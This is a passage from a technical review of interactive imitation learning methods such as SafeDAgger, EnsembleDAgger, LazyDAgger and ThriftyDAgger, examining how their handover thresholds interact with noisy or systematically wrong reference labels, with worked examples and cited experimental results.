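When the learner and the reference make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so neither kind of filter records the state. If the reference's mistake was a random error, it will probably answer correctly on the next visit, and a filter on observed disagreement will then record the state. If the mistake is systematic, the two policies agree on every visit and neither filter ever records the state.

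Shared mistakes are likely because the learner gets its behaviour from the reference. Suppose the learner in the example is still wrong in 2,000 states, including all 500 where the reference is wrong, because it has copied those errors. The two policies now disagree in 1,500 states, and the reference is right in all of them, so the new data contains no wrong labels. After learning from it perfectly, the learner still makes the 500 copied errors, and the filter can't detect them because the two policies no longer disagree.

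Recording every state would not correct these errors either, but it would leave the wrong labels in the dataset, where a second reference or an audit could find them. A disagreement filter keeps those states out of the new data.

A similar weakness exists in active learning, where a model chooses which examples people label. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes algorithms that keep a set of candidate classifiers and request a label only where at least two candidates disagree. If the true classifier is among the candidates, any answer they all agree on is right, so a label would add nothing. But if a wrong label has eliminated the true classifier, the remaining candidates may agree on a wrong answer that the algorithm never checks. These algorithms have extensions for noisy labels, but SafeDAgger has no comparable safeguard.

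### The noise floor

Steering is continuous, and a human driver does not steer in exactly the same way twice. Suppose the reference's steering in each state follows a normal distribution around a sensible mean, and the learner has learned that mean perfectly. The learner has nothing left to correct, but it still differs from the reference's noisy answers. Noise alone can exceed the steering difference of 0.05 that SafeDAgger allows:

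| Standard deviation of the reference's steering | States where a perfect learner exceeds the threshold | Ideal classifier's probability of "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.2% | 0.988 |
| 0.05 | 31.7% | 0.683 |
| 0.10 | 61.7% | 0.383 |

The middle column shows the noise floor, which is the share of states that a filter on observed disagreement will keep recording no matter how good the learner becomes. At a standard deviation of 0.05, that is almost a third of all states. The filter also discards every label close to the mean, so the labels it keeps are the noisiest, with an average squared error about 2.5 times that of the full set.

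If the reference's errors are symmetrical, the labels the filter keeps still average out to the right action, though it takes more of them. Asymmetrical errors do more damage. For example, if a driver usually steers slightly too little and occasionally far too much, the filter may keep only the large oversteers and bias the learner towards oversteering.

An ideal classifier with its cut-off at one half switches from calling every state safe to calling every state unsafe when the standard deviation of the noise rises above about 0.074. The perfect learner therefore always drives below that value and never drives above it. If the noise varies from place to place, say 0.02 on straights and 0.1 in bends, the learner drives on the straights and the reference drives in the bends. All the new labels then come from the bends, where the reference is least consistent.

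A developer can estimate the noise floor before setting a threshold by querying the reference twice on the same states. If the noise in the two answers is independent, the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times that of a single answer. This test does not detect systematic errors, because they are the same both times.

### Tests on noisy labels

Experiments in image classification support the warning about observed disagreement. An example's loss is high when the model gives its label a low probability, so selecting high-loss examples resembles selecting large observed disagreements. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, tested a rule that trains on the tenth of each large random batch with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this rule reached 90% accuracy and uniform selection reached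 87%. After they randomly changed 10% of the labels, the rule ended at 28% and uniform selection at 85%. The rule overwhelmingly chose examples with corrupted labels.

This matches the arithmetic for a learner that is more accurate than its labels. The test is harsher than using a disagreement filter in imitation learning, because the rule can select the same wrong labels on every pass through the data. Still, the test shows that a rule that helps with clean labels can fail badly when one label in ten is wrong.

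Mindermann and colleagues fixed the problem by subtracting the loss of a second model, trained on separate data. A random wrong label has a high loss under both models, so its score drops, while an example that only the first model gets wrong keeps a high score. With the same noisy labels, this method reached 91%. It would help less against a systematic error, because a second model trained on the same reference's labels would learn the error too.

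Selecting examples before seeing their labels avoids the worst of this, but the selected data still contains wrong labels. In a method called Decoupling, two networks train only on examples where their predictions differ, whatever the label. *Co-teaching* (2018) points out that wrong labels are spread evenly across all the examples, so the ones where the networks disagree include them too. The same is true of the random slips above, where the share of wrong labels stays at 5%.

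Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, found that Decoupling alone could not handle noisy labels. They added a second filter that keeps only the small-loss examples among those where the networks disagree. It relies on neural networks' tendency to fit correct labels before memorising wrong ones. This filter does the opposite of SafeDAgger's, since it discards the labels that conflict most with the network's current prediction. In imitation learning, those could include the corrections a bad learner needs most.

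The most direct test of whether active selection concentrates bad labels gives a milder result. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) compared random selection with uncertainty sampling, which requests labels for the examples closest to the model's decision boundary. It used three two-class datasets, with 100 repetitions per dataset and up to 120 labels per run. With clean labels, uncertainty sampling improved average balanced accuracy by 1.09 to 1.77 percentage points.

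Uy then added two kinds of noise, each at rates up to 30%. Uniform noise affected all examples equally, while difficulty-dependent noise made errors more likely on difficult examples. On a breast cancer dataset, difficulty-dependent noise reduced uncertainty sampling's advantage over random selection by 0.84 to 1.26 points more than uniform noise did at six of the eight noise rates. The other two datasets showed no such effect. On all three, uncertainty sampling still outperformed random selection on average at every noise rate.

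Errors on hard cases could hurt because the selection collects more wrong labels, or because each wrong label near the boundary does more damage. To separate these effects, Uy compared difficulty-dependent noise with evenly spread noise at a rate that gave about the same number of wrong labels. The location of the errors caused no apparent extra damage, and on one dataset two of the comparisons significantly favoured the difficulty-dependent noise. In these tests, then, the benefit of better-chosen examples outweighed the harm from the added errors.

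The study is careful, but its setup favours selection in some ways. Every run began with 20 labels that were guaranteed correct, no example had more than a 45% chance of a wrong label, and the learner was a simple logistic regression. A systematic error makes the chance of a wrong label close to 100% in the states it affects. The results therefore show that active selection can still work under moderate noise, but they provide little evidence about a reference that is reliably wrong in some states.

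A test with more regular errors gave a less encouraging result. *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreements* (2021) raised the labels of 5,000 or 10,000 handwritten digits in a larger pool by one, so that a 3 was labelled 4. The paper reports that two common selection rules, one based on the variance of the model's predictions and the other on disagreement between versions of the model, were likely to sample the mislabelled digits. Its explanation is that those examples change the model the most.

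A state can also be a poor choice even when its label is right. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight active learning methods on answering questions about pictures, using five models and four datasets. The methods did not consistently beat random selection. They tended to select groups of questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as those that required reading text in the image. Removing half of the pool, mostly such questions, made active learning two to three times as sample-efficient as random selection.

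Labelling errors were rare in those datasets, so this is not evidence that selection concentrates wrong labels. It more closely resembles the case of the robot with the blocked camera, where a gate that keeps querying a persistent disagreement will use up its queries on labels the learner cannot learn from.

### When errors are not independent

The worked example assumed that the reference is equally reliable everywhere, but in practice fog, clutter and unusual situations are likely to be difficult for both policies. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) describes how examples that are hard to label tend to lie close together in a model's representation of the data, forming "noise clusters". It also assumes that a person who mislabels an example will probably make the same error if shown it again.

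Suppose both policies are wrong in 200 of the example's 10,000 states, instead of 100, while their overall error rates stay at 5% and 20%. A filter on observed disagreement now records 300 wrong labels out of 2,100, or 14.3%, which is slightly better than before, but 200 of the reference's mistakes stay hidden. The extra overlap would worsen the data from a gate that perfectly picked out the 2,000 states where the learner is wrong, perhaps from the learner's uncertainty. That gate would record all 200 shared mistakes, so 10% of its labels would be wrong, compared with 5% if the errors were independent.

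Shafir and colleagues respond to bad labels by changing where the next query goes. After each batch, a filter marks labels that look wrong given the others. The method treats the area around a suspicious label as still unlabelled, so the next query there is for a similar example rather than the same one. A second version makes further queries in an area less likely if errors cluster there. On a set of photographs, about 40% of which people had mislabelled, the second version generally did slightly better than both the first version and the original selection rule.

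Human interventions on robots violate the independence assumption in another way, because the person decides when to step in. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real corrections of robot arms and found that people intervene when the robot stops making progress, and that their corrections are often suboptimal. The corrections can also diverge from the learner's policy as training goes on. These labels come mostly from states where the task has already gone badly, so a person's error rate in ordinary operation may not predict well how many of the labels are wrong.

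### Disagreement between language models

On-policy distillation is a modern test of the same idea. The learner, a small language model, writes an answer. The reference, a larger model, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at each step of that answer, and the learner is trained to match those probabilities.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, measured the value of individual corrections without training the learner on them. While the learner solved maths problems, the reference replaced some of the tokens on which the two models disagreed. The learner alone solved 28.4% of the problems and the reference 76.9%. Replacing about 23 tokens per attempt, chosen at random from the disagreements, raised the learner's accuracy to 36.1%. Replacing a similar number at the largest disagreements gave an accuracy 15.4 or 18.1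 percentage points higher than random choice did, depending on the measure of disagreement.

This is good evidence that large disagreements mark valuable corrections when the reference is much better than the learner, which is consistent with the formula above. On problems that the learner solved and the reference did not, the replacements lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 18.8%. That is a drop from five correct answers to three in only 16 attempts, so the replacements can do harm, but the sample is too small to show how often they do.

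The size of a disagreement is a much poorer guide to whether the learner has failed. *DiffGate* (Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh, 2026) tested whether the average disagreement over a whole answer could separate correct answers from incorrect ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, it scored 0.50 and 0.49 in mathematics and 0.60 in code. Some disagreements are only differences of style, and large ones can fall on ordinary tokens far from the decisive error. The method therefore checks each final answer automatically, and the reference guides only the failed attempts.

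Some disagreements also make poor training material even when the reference is right. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable*, found that corrections help more when the learner already considers the reference's preferred option plausible. Raw disagreement doesn't distinguish these cases from ones where the learner considers that option very unlikely. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) adds that ranking by disagreement can put too much weight on harmful tokens to which both models give a low probability. The ratio between two tiny probabilities can still be large.

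### Separating the noise from the reference

If the reference's errors are random, a learner that queries without a disagreement filter can outperform it. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, trained small language models to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 7. The reference gave a random token 20% of the time, and it gave only random tokens once an attempt contained an error. Cloning and standard on-policy distillation had learned nothing useful after more than a million interactions with the reference. A version of on-policy distillation in which the learner always wrote its most probable token reached perfect accuracy.

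That method queried the reference throughout the learner's attempts, so the correct answers could outnumber the random ones. A filter on observed disagreement would discard many of those correct answers, and the remaining labels would no longer have the 20% error rate that the method is designed for.

Sriraman and colleagues show that if the kind of error is unknown, even unlimited labels may not be enough to distinguish between different combinations of a clean reference and a fault. To rule this out, they assume that the clean reference always takes the same action in a given state, and that no wrong action is common enough to rival it. A systematic error breaks the second assumption because the reference usually takes the wrong action in the affected states.

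## EnsembleDAgger, LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger: thresholds for doubt, handover and budget

SafeDAgger uses one disagreement threshold to decide when the reference takes over, when it gives control back and how many labels the learner gets. Three later methods separate these decisions. EnsembleDAgger adds a limit on the learner's uncertainty, LazyDAgger uses separate thresholds for starting and ending an intervention, and ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds from the share of steps at which a person is willing to be interrupted. These methods were designed to make training safer or reduce the supervisor's work. None of the original experiments used a deliberately faulty reference, so the effect of bad labels has to be inferred mostly from the methods' rules.

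### EnsembleDAgger: two conditions for acting

A learner can match the reference by chance in a state it knows nothing about. EnsembleDAgger guards against this by also testing whether the state resembles the recorded ones. The learner is an ensemble, meaning several neural networks trained on the same task. Near the recorded states, the labels pull these copies towards the same answer. Far from them, nothing does, and their answers spread out. The mean of their answers is the learner's action ā, and the variance σ² serves as the novelty score, which Menda and colleagues call doubt. The learner acts only if both of these hold, where a\* is the reference's action:

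‖ā − a\*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ

Suppose τ is 0.0025, χ is 0.001 and the ensemble has five copies:

| Situation | Steering of the five copies | Variance | Reference | Squared difference from the mean | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar straight | 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 | 0.0002 | 0.12 | 0.0004 | Learner |
| Strange junction | −0.20, −0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.045 | 0.12 | 0.0004 | Reference |
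| Familiar bend | 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 | 0.0002 | 0.30 | 0.04 | Reference |

At the junction, the average of the copies' actions happens to be close to the reference's action, so only the high variance shows that their predictions are unreliable. The variance is low in the bend, where the copies agree on an action far from the reference's, and only the difference between the average and the reference's action reveals this gap.

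Menda and colleagues use doubt as a stand-in for danger. They assume that a competent reference stays away from dangerous states, so a state unlike any in its data is more likely to be near a dangerous one. They chose two fixed limits because these are easier to interpret, though ideally the permitted difference would shrink smoothly as doubt grows. They acknowledge that the assumption fails where the reference must regularly pass close to danger to do its job. They give no method for choosing τ and χ.

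Checking the first condition requires a\*, the action a query would provide. Menda and colleagues point out that a high variance makes this check unnecessary, but the reference then has to act, so it supplies an action anyway. With both conditions in force, the reference supplies an action at every step, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) also notes. EnsembleDAgger adds all these actions to the training data. It decides who has control, but it doesn't reduce queries or filter labels. Only a gate that uses the variance alone can avoid querying the reference in familiar states.

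The experiments suggest that such a gate would lose little. In the pendulum task, Menda and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that each rule let the learner act in the same fraction of all states. Under the variance rule, the states where the learner could act clustered around those already labelled. The learner controlled the pendulum until it reached the edge of this region, where the reference took over, so the new labels extended the old data outwards.

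The next experiment fixed the thresholds in advance and ran six rounds, with 30 repetitions. A failure meant that the pendulum reached a state from which even the reference could not balance it. The variance rule with χ = 0.001 had no failures, and its learner improved faster than the disagreement rule's learner did with τ at either 0.1 or 0.05. The disagreement rule had failures in some runs at both settings, and lowering τ made them rarer but slowed learning.

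On HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, the ensemble had five networks, and each of seven rounds added one run of at most 100 steps. Menda and colleagues tried five values of each threshold and five pairs of values for the combined rule, and sampled each setting's performance 100 times. For any given loss in the joint score of learner and reference, the variance rule produced a better learner than the disagreement rule. Combining the two always raised the joint score, as expected, since the reference then acts more often. The combined rule produced a slightly better learner than variance alone at only one of the five pairs. The disagreement rule, which needs the reference's action, therefore served mainly to protect against a confident learner's mistakes.

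### Errors that every copy has learned

That protection depends on the reference being right. If all five copies choose the correct action and the reference chooses a wrong one, the difference exceeds τ and the rule gives control to the reference, which takes the wrong action.

The variance condition handles slips and systematic errors differently. Ensembles often train each copy on a bootstrap sample, N labels drawn at random with replacement from a dataset of N. Any one label is missing from about 37% of such samples. A single wrong label will be in some copies' samples and not others, so their predictions may differ near that state. If the same error appears ten times in similar states, the chance that a given sample contains none of the ten is about 1 in 22,000. Every copy is then likely to learn the error, and the variance will be low because the wrong labels are consistent.

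More elaborate uncertainty measures don't necessarily help. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) proves that its own measure of the model's uncertainty is zero whenever all the copies make the same prediction, whatever that prediction is. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) give an example of confident agreement on a wrong answer. They trained an ensemble on a curve with one stretch that was hard to learn. Regularisation, which discourages complicated fits, kept the networks from recovering the curve there, so their predictions were systematically off, yet the estimated uncertainty stayed low. The labels on that stretch were almost free of noise, so the error came from the training, not the data. Variance misses errors from either source because it measures how far the copies are from one another, not how far their average is from the truth.

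Suppose a reference always enters a certain roundabout too fast. On the first visit the copies disagree, so the reference drives and its actions are added to the dataset as labels. After several visits the copies agree with one another and with the reference, so both conditions hold and the learner enters the roundabout too fast on its own. Falling doubt shows that the learner has learned the labels, but a supervisor could easily mistake it for evidence that the labels were good.

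### LazyDAgger: one threshold to take over, another to hand back

LazyDAgger keeps SafeDAgger's classifier and addresses the interruptions. Hoque and colleagues measure a supervisor's burden as

B = L · C + D

Here C is the number of context switches (changes of control in either direction), D is the number of actions the supervisor takes, and L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Each intervention involves two switches. If a switch takes as long as five actions, ten two-action interventions take as long as 120 actions, while two ten-action interventions take as long as 40.

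With a single threshold, control switches back and forth because the score tends to stay near the threshold. A takeover happens when the score has just crossed it, so a small correction is enough to bring the score back. The following invented sequence uses a takeover threshold of 0.05 in steering difference and, for LazyDAgger, a return threshold of a quarter of that, 0.0125. For simplicity, the sequence is the same whoever is driving, and SafeDAgger's classifier is always right.

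| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering difference | 0.052 | 0.047 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.053 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| SafeDAgger | Ref. | Learner | Ref. | Learner | Ref. | Learner | Learner | Learner | Learner |
| LazyDAgger | Ref. | Ref. | Ref. | Ref. | Ref. | Ref. | Ref. | Ref. | Learner |

In the table, SafeDAgger switches control six times and LazyDAgger twice. LazyDAgger switches less often because it uses hysteresis, like a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 to avoid switching repeatedly around 20. But the reference acts eight times under LazyDAgger, compared with three under SafeDAgger.

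LazyDAgger also changes the score once the supervisor is acting. It can then observe the supervisor's actions, so it compares each one directly with the action the learner would have taken. It needs the classifier's prediction only to start an intervention, so a classifier that wrongly outputs "safe" just after a takeover can no longer end the intervention.

The third change is to add random noise to the supervisor's actions before the robot carries them out. A skilled supervisor quickly returns the robot to its usual path, where the labels are similar. The noise pushes the robot off that path, so the supervisor demonstrates more recoveries. The dataset stores the supervisor's intended action, so the noise changes which states the learner sees without corrupting the labels.

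### Fewer switches, more labels

Hoque and colleagues tested LazyDAgger on three simulated walking and running robots, using three random seeds and a reference policy trained by reinforcement learning. It made 79% fewer context switches than SafeDAgger on HalfCheetah, 56% fewer on Walker2D and 46% fewer on Ant, and its learners performed as well or better. It also used 88% fewer supervisor actions than DAgger.

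Whether that saves a supervisor's time depends on L, the burden of one switch measured in actions. LazyDAgger had a lower total burden than SafeDAgger on HalfCheetah for any L, on Walker2D when L was above 4.3, and on Ant when L was above 7.6. On Ant, SafeDAgger requested far fewer actions but produced a worse learner. Hoque and colleagues suggest that SafeDAgger ended interventions too early.

They also removed the new parts one at a time. Ending interventions with the classifier's prediction instead of the true difference made the learner worse on two of the three robots, and removing the noise made it worse on all three. Both reduced versions also requested fewer supervisor actions, so it's unclear whether the full method's learners did better because their labels were more useful or only because they had more of them.

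The physical experiment tested only the handover. A two-armed robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. Its policy came from 20 demonstrations and did not change during the test, and the noise was off. Each method had ten trials:

| Method | Successes | Context switches | Human actions | Robot actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, no help | 0/10 | – | – | 119 |
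| SafeDAgger's rule | 2/10 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
| LazyDAgger's rule | 8/10 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

A difference of two against eight is unlikely to be chance, even with ten trials each. LazyDAgger's rule required nine more human actions but 32 fewer switches, so it takes less of the person's time whenever a switch takes longer than 0.28 of an action. Both of its failures happened because the classifier did not trigger an intervention although the true difference was large, so a better rule for ending interventions would not have prevented them.

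### How a faulty reference affects long interventions

LazyDAgger uses predicted disagreement to decide when to start an intervention and observed disagreement to decide when to end it. It stores each label before measuring the disagreement, so a slip by the reference can prolong the intervention but can't affect whether its own label enters the data. Random slips are therefore no more common in the new labels than in the reference's actions generally, whereas a filter on observed disagreement would select them disproportionately.

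The strict return threshold that prevents flipping can still waste a lot of an inconsistent supervisor's time. Suppose again that a learner has perfectly learned the average steering of an inconsistent reference. If the reference's standard deviation is 0.05, the difference has about a 20% chance of falling below 0.0125 at each step, so an unnecessary intervention lasts about five steps on average. With a standard deviation of 0.10, it lasts about ten. If control returned as soon as the difference fell below 0.05, the averages would be about 1.5 and 2.6 steps.

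Systematic errors in the reference policy are worse. If the reference always cuts a bend that the learner takes correctly, their actions stay far apart all the way round, so the reference keeps control and every step adds a wrong label. With SafeDAgger, a classifier error might have returned control to the learner partway round and so prevented some of the wrong labels, but LazyDAgger removes that error.

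The simulations give some evidence of how LazyDAgger copes with an inconsistent reference. The HalfCheetah reference was reliable, with an average reward of 5,331 and a standard deviation of 118. The Walker2D reference averaged 3,492 with a standard deviation of 1,110, and the Ant reference averaged 4,493 with a standard deviation of 1,580. Hoque and colleagues report that this inconsistency made the learning curves for Walker2D and Ant vary more. LazyDAgger still matched or beat the other methods on both. But all the methods had the same reference, and the researchers didn't count the bad labels, so this doesn't show that LazyDAgger's selection kept bad labels out of the training data.

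### ThriftyDAgger: novelty and the chance of success

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) argues that, of the two earlier scores, novelty misses familiar states that demand precision, such as the moment when a gripper closes on a ring, and disagreement counts a large difference as equally serious in open space and at the grasp. The method keeps novelty and adds an estimate of whether the learner will finish the task.

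ThriftyDAgger measures a state's novelty by training five policies on bootstrap samples of the supervisor's data. It computes how much the five policies' actions vary in each component, such as movement in one direction or rotation of the gripper, and averages these variances.

The second score comes from a network Q that estimates the discounted chance of reaching a goal state if the learner takes action a in state s and then carries on by itself:

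Q(s, a) = E[Σₖ γᵏ · 1(the state k steps later is a goal state)]

The term 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An episode ends at the goal, so at most one term of the sum is nonzero. With γ = 0.9999, success after 175 steps, the longest episode in the simulations, still counts as 0.98, so Q is close to the undiscounted probability of success. The training target is 1 in a goal state and, in any other state, γ times the network's estimate for the next state and the learner's next action. Risk is 1 − Q.

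To train this network, the developer needs a success detector and some runs in which the learner acts alone. In the simulations, the learner made ten such runs every 2,000 steps. The estimate can be coarse because it only has to separate clearly risky states from the rest.

Hoque and colleagues show an example of each trigger on the project's website. In one episode, the gripper missed the ring and reached an unfamiliar state, so novelty triggered the handover. In another, the ring started in an awkward position for a weak early policy, and the low chance of success triggered the handover.

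### Thresholds from a budget

A high novelty score or a high risk score is enough to start an intervention. The supervisor sets both thresholds by choosing a target rate α, the share of steps at which they are willing to be called. The novelty threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of the novelty scores over all the states the learner has visited, so a share α of those scores exceeds it. The risk threshold is the same quantile of the risk scores.

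Take ten visited states and a target of 20%:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | **0.15** | **0.30** |
| Risk | 0.10 | **0.62** | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | **0.70** |

Two of the ten states should exceed each threshold, so each is set at the eighth-lowest score, which is 0.08 for novelty and 0.55 for risk. States 9 and 10 exceed the novelty threshold and states 2 and 10 exceed the risk threshold, so three states (30%) trigger a handover, although the target was 20%. The combined rate can range from α, if the same states exceed both thresholds, to 2α, if no state exceeds both.

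Control returns to the learner when its action differs from the supervisor's by less than the average difference on the supervisor's states and its risk is below the median risk of the visited states. The median in the example is 0.275, so state 8, with a risk of 0.30, would keep an intervention going, although it would not start one.

The average difference is a sensible return threshold when the supervisor is inconsistent, because it grows with the inconsistency. A learner that matched the supervisor's average steering would meet this condition about two-thirds of the time, however noisy the steering. The risk condition is stricter, since about half of the visited states fail it.

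### Simulation results

The main simulation was a peg insertion task, in which a robot arm picks up a ring and threads it over a cylinder. A person provided 30 demonstrations (2,687 labels) and then made corrections by keyboard during 10,000 steps of training per method. The target rate was 1%. The table counts only the labels added during training, and each success rate comes from 100 tests without help:

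| Method | Interventions | Added labels | Labels per intervention | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 4.6 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 12.1 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 13.8 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 87 | 936 | 10.8 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 60 | 2,555 | 42.6 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 49.4 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best learner, beating even HG-DAgger, in which the person chose when to step in. With the person available during testing, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger each succeeded in all 20 runs, compared with 17 for SafeDAgger and 11 for LazyDAgger.

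But the 1% target did not limit the number of labels. The person acted in 42% of the training steps, because the average intervention lasted almost 50 steps. ThriftyDAgger therefore trained on about four times as many new labels as LazyDAgger, which could explain part of its lead but not all of it. The version of ThriftyDAgger without novelty had nearly three times as many labels as the version without risk and did no better. SafeDAgger had more labels than LazyDAgger and did much worse.

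Hoque and colleagues report that novelty triggered switches at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. Each rate is close to the target, but their sum, 1.94%, is almost twice the target. The reported total of 84 interventions works out to less than that sum, about 1.4% of the steps the robot took by itself.

On a harder block stacking task, the success rates were 3% for SafeDAgger, 40% for LazyDAgger, 52% for ThriftyDAgger and 56% for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger added 4,196 labels, while HG-DAgger added 2,858. If the supervisor's time matters most and interruptions matter little, ThriftyDAgger was a worse choice than HG-DAgger on this task.

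### Cable routing and the user study

In the physical experiment, a surgical robot used camera images to thread a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. Training began with 25 demonstrations and lasted 1,500 steps. ThriftyDAgger's learner then succeeded alone in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger's in 10, while behaviour cloning never succeeded. The two-trial difference is too small to rank ThriftyDAgger above HG-DAgger, and the experiment did not include SafeDAgger or LazyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger called the person 27 times and collected 347 labels, compared with 31 times and 301 labels for HG-DAgger. In practice, ThriftyDAgger freed the person from having to watch the robot all the time.

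The user study measured this benefit directly. Ten people each supervised three simulated peg insertion robots for 350 steps per method, in random order. Between requests for help, they played a memory game of matching pairs of cards. Under HG-DAgger they watched the robots continuously and did not play. The figures are averages per participant:

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
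|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best method, and participants found 58% more pairs. Participants rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more demanding and frustrating than the other two methods. Some felt that SafeDAgger's robots kept requesting help in nearly identical states.

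Even so, participants using ThriftyDAgger spent about half of the 350 steps operating a robot. The study is good evidence about supervision, but each method ran for so few steps that it is weak evidence about how well the learners improve. The sample is small, but the gap in completed tasks is large compared with the variation between people (a standard deviation of about two tasks).

### Later tests of both methods

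Newer work still uses these methods as standard comparisons. *Physical AI* uses ThriftyDAgger as its example of a robot that requests help by itself, and Firouzkouhi and colleagues include both it and EnsembleDAgger in a benchmark of calibrated thresholds. Two other retests found weaknesses in how the methods decide when to request help.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, gave each method 2,000 steps of a reference's time in a driving simulator. In their version of EnsembleDAgger, high variance alone is enough to start a query. Its learner succeeded in 60% of test drives, ThriftyDAgger's in 58% and HG-DAgger's in 61%. HG-DAgger used only about 900 of the reference's actions because the other steps went to monitoring. Their own method, which trains a network to predict when the learner will deviate from the reference,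 reached 82%. The success rates average the best checkpoint from each of five training runs, so they are all somewhat optimistic.

One example shows that the variance can fail to detect when the learner needs help and can also trigger unnecessary requests. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the variance stayed below the threshold, although the learner needed help. In a curve the learner already handled well, the variance exceeded the threshold and triggered a request. On a simple test road, ThriftyDAgger kept requesting help along a whole row of obstacles, including in states it had often visited.

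Quantile thresholds make such requests hard to avoid. If training halves every novelty score in the ten-state example, the threshold halves too, and states 9 and 10 still exceed it. ThriftyDAgger always classes some share of the visited states as the most novel, even when the learner handles all of them well. Quantile thresholds are more dangerous when a new task is difficult almost everywhere, because they rise with the scores and the learner keeps control in states where a fixed threshold would have triggered a request.

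*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) tested ThriftyDAgger with a large pretrained robot policy on four real tasks, such as stacking blocks and taking bread from a toaster. Two rounds of corrections raised its average success rate from 49% to 52.5%. The paper's own method, which requests help when a video model's estimate of task progress falls or stalls, reached 64%. The researchers found that ThriftyDAgger often interrupted runs that were going well, especially in early rounds. Each rate is based on 20 runs per task, so differences on a single task mean little. Once a person took over, they kept control until the episode ended, so the comparison tests ThriftyDAgger's rule for starting interventions but not its rule for ending them.

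In the driving test, the learners copied an imperfect reference, a trained network that completed 84% of its drives. Cai and colleagues list their assumption that the reference behaves correctly as a limitation, but they did not measure how its failures affected the labels each method collected.

### What a budget does to bad labels

A budget reduces the number of wrong labels only if it reduces the total number of labels. If the person in the peg insertion task had made random errors in 5% of their actions, LazyDAgger would have recorded about 50 wrong labels and ThriftyDAgger about 208, although both methods interrupted the person about equally often. A developer who wants to limit wrong labels should therefore cap the supervisor's actions as well as the interventions. With a cap of 1,000 actions and the same error rate, about 50 labels would still be wrong, and the developer could not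 tell from the budget which ones.

The share of bad labels may also exceed the supervisor's overall error rate, because the budget concentrates queries on novel and risky states, where the supervisor may make more mistakes. For example, someone controlling a gripper by keyboard probably makes more mistakes when grasping an object than when moving the gripper through open space.

Unlike variance and disagreement, the success estimate can reveal a fault that the learner has copied from its supervisor. Suppose the learner has learned a grasp that usually drops the ring. All five copies of its policy agree with one another and with the supervisor, so novelty and disagreement are both low. But the learner's runs keep failing, so Q falls and the risk score can trigger a request, because the success signal comes from the task and doesn't depend on the supervisor's actions.

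ThriftyDAgger then sends the request to the same supervisor, who demonstrates the faulty grasp again. The risk score estimates how likely the learner is to fail, not whether the supervisor would do better. It also barely reflects errors that only waste time. With γ = 0.9999, a detour of 50 steps lowers the score by about half a percent if the robot still reaches the goal before the episode ends.

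ThriftyDAgger could have used the same success signal to check the labels. During training on the peg insertion task, the learner and the supervisor together failed in 10 of 86 episodes, whereas HG-DAgger had no failures in 83. Hoque and colleagues don't say whether the supervisor erred, the request came too late or time ran out. ThriftyDAgger kept every action the supervisor took in those ten episodes. A developer could at least have reviewed these actions first, though discarding them all would be crude because a failed attempt can contain many good actions.

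## CRSAIL, ConformalDAgger and ASkDAgger: thresholds set by calibration

Zhang and Cho set SafeDAgger's threshold from one network's training errors, and EnsembleDAgger included no method for choosing its limits. In three newer methods, the developer calibrates the gate by scoring a sample of cases and using the results to set the threshold. The score measures novelty in CRSAIL, the gap between the two policies' actions in ConformalDAgger, and the learner's uncertainty about a plan in ASkDAgger. Calibration makes a gate more predictable, but all three methods treat the reference's answers as correct.

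### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that turns a rough measure of uncertainty into a threshold with a known error rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets out the most common version:

1. Choose a score that is high for unusual or badly predicted cases.
2. Compute it for n calibration cases and sort the results.
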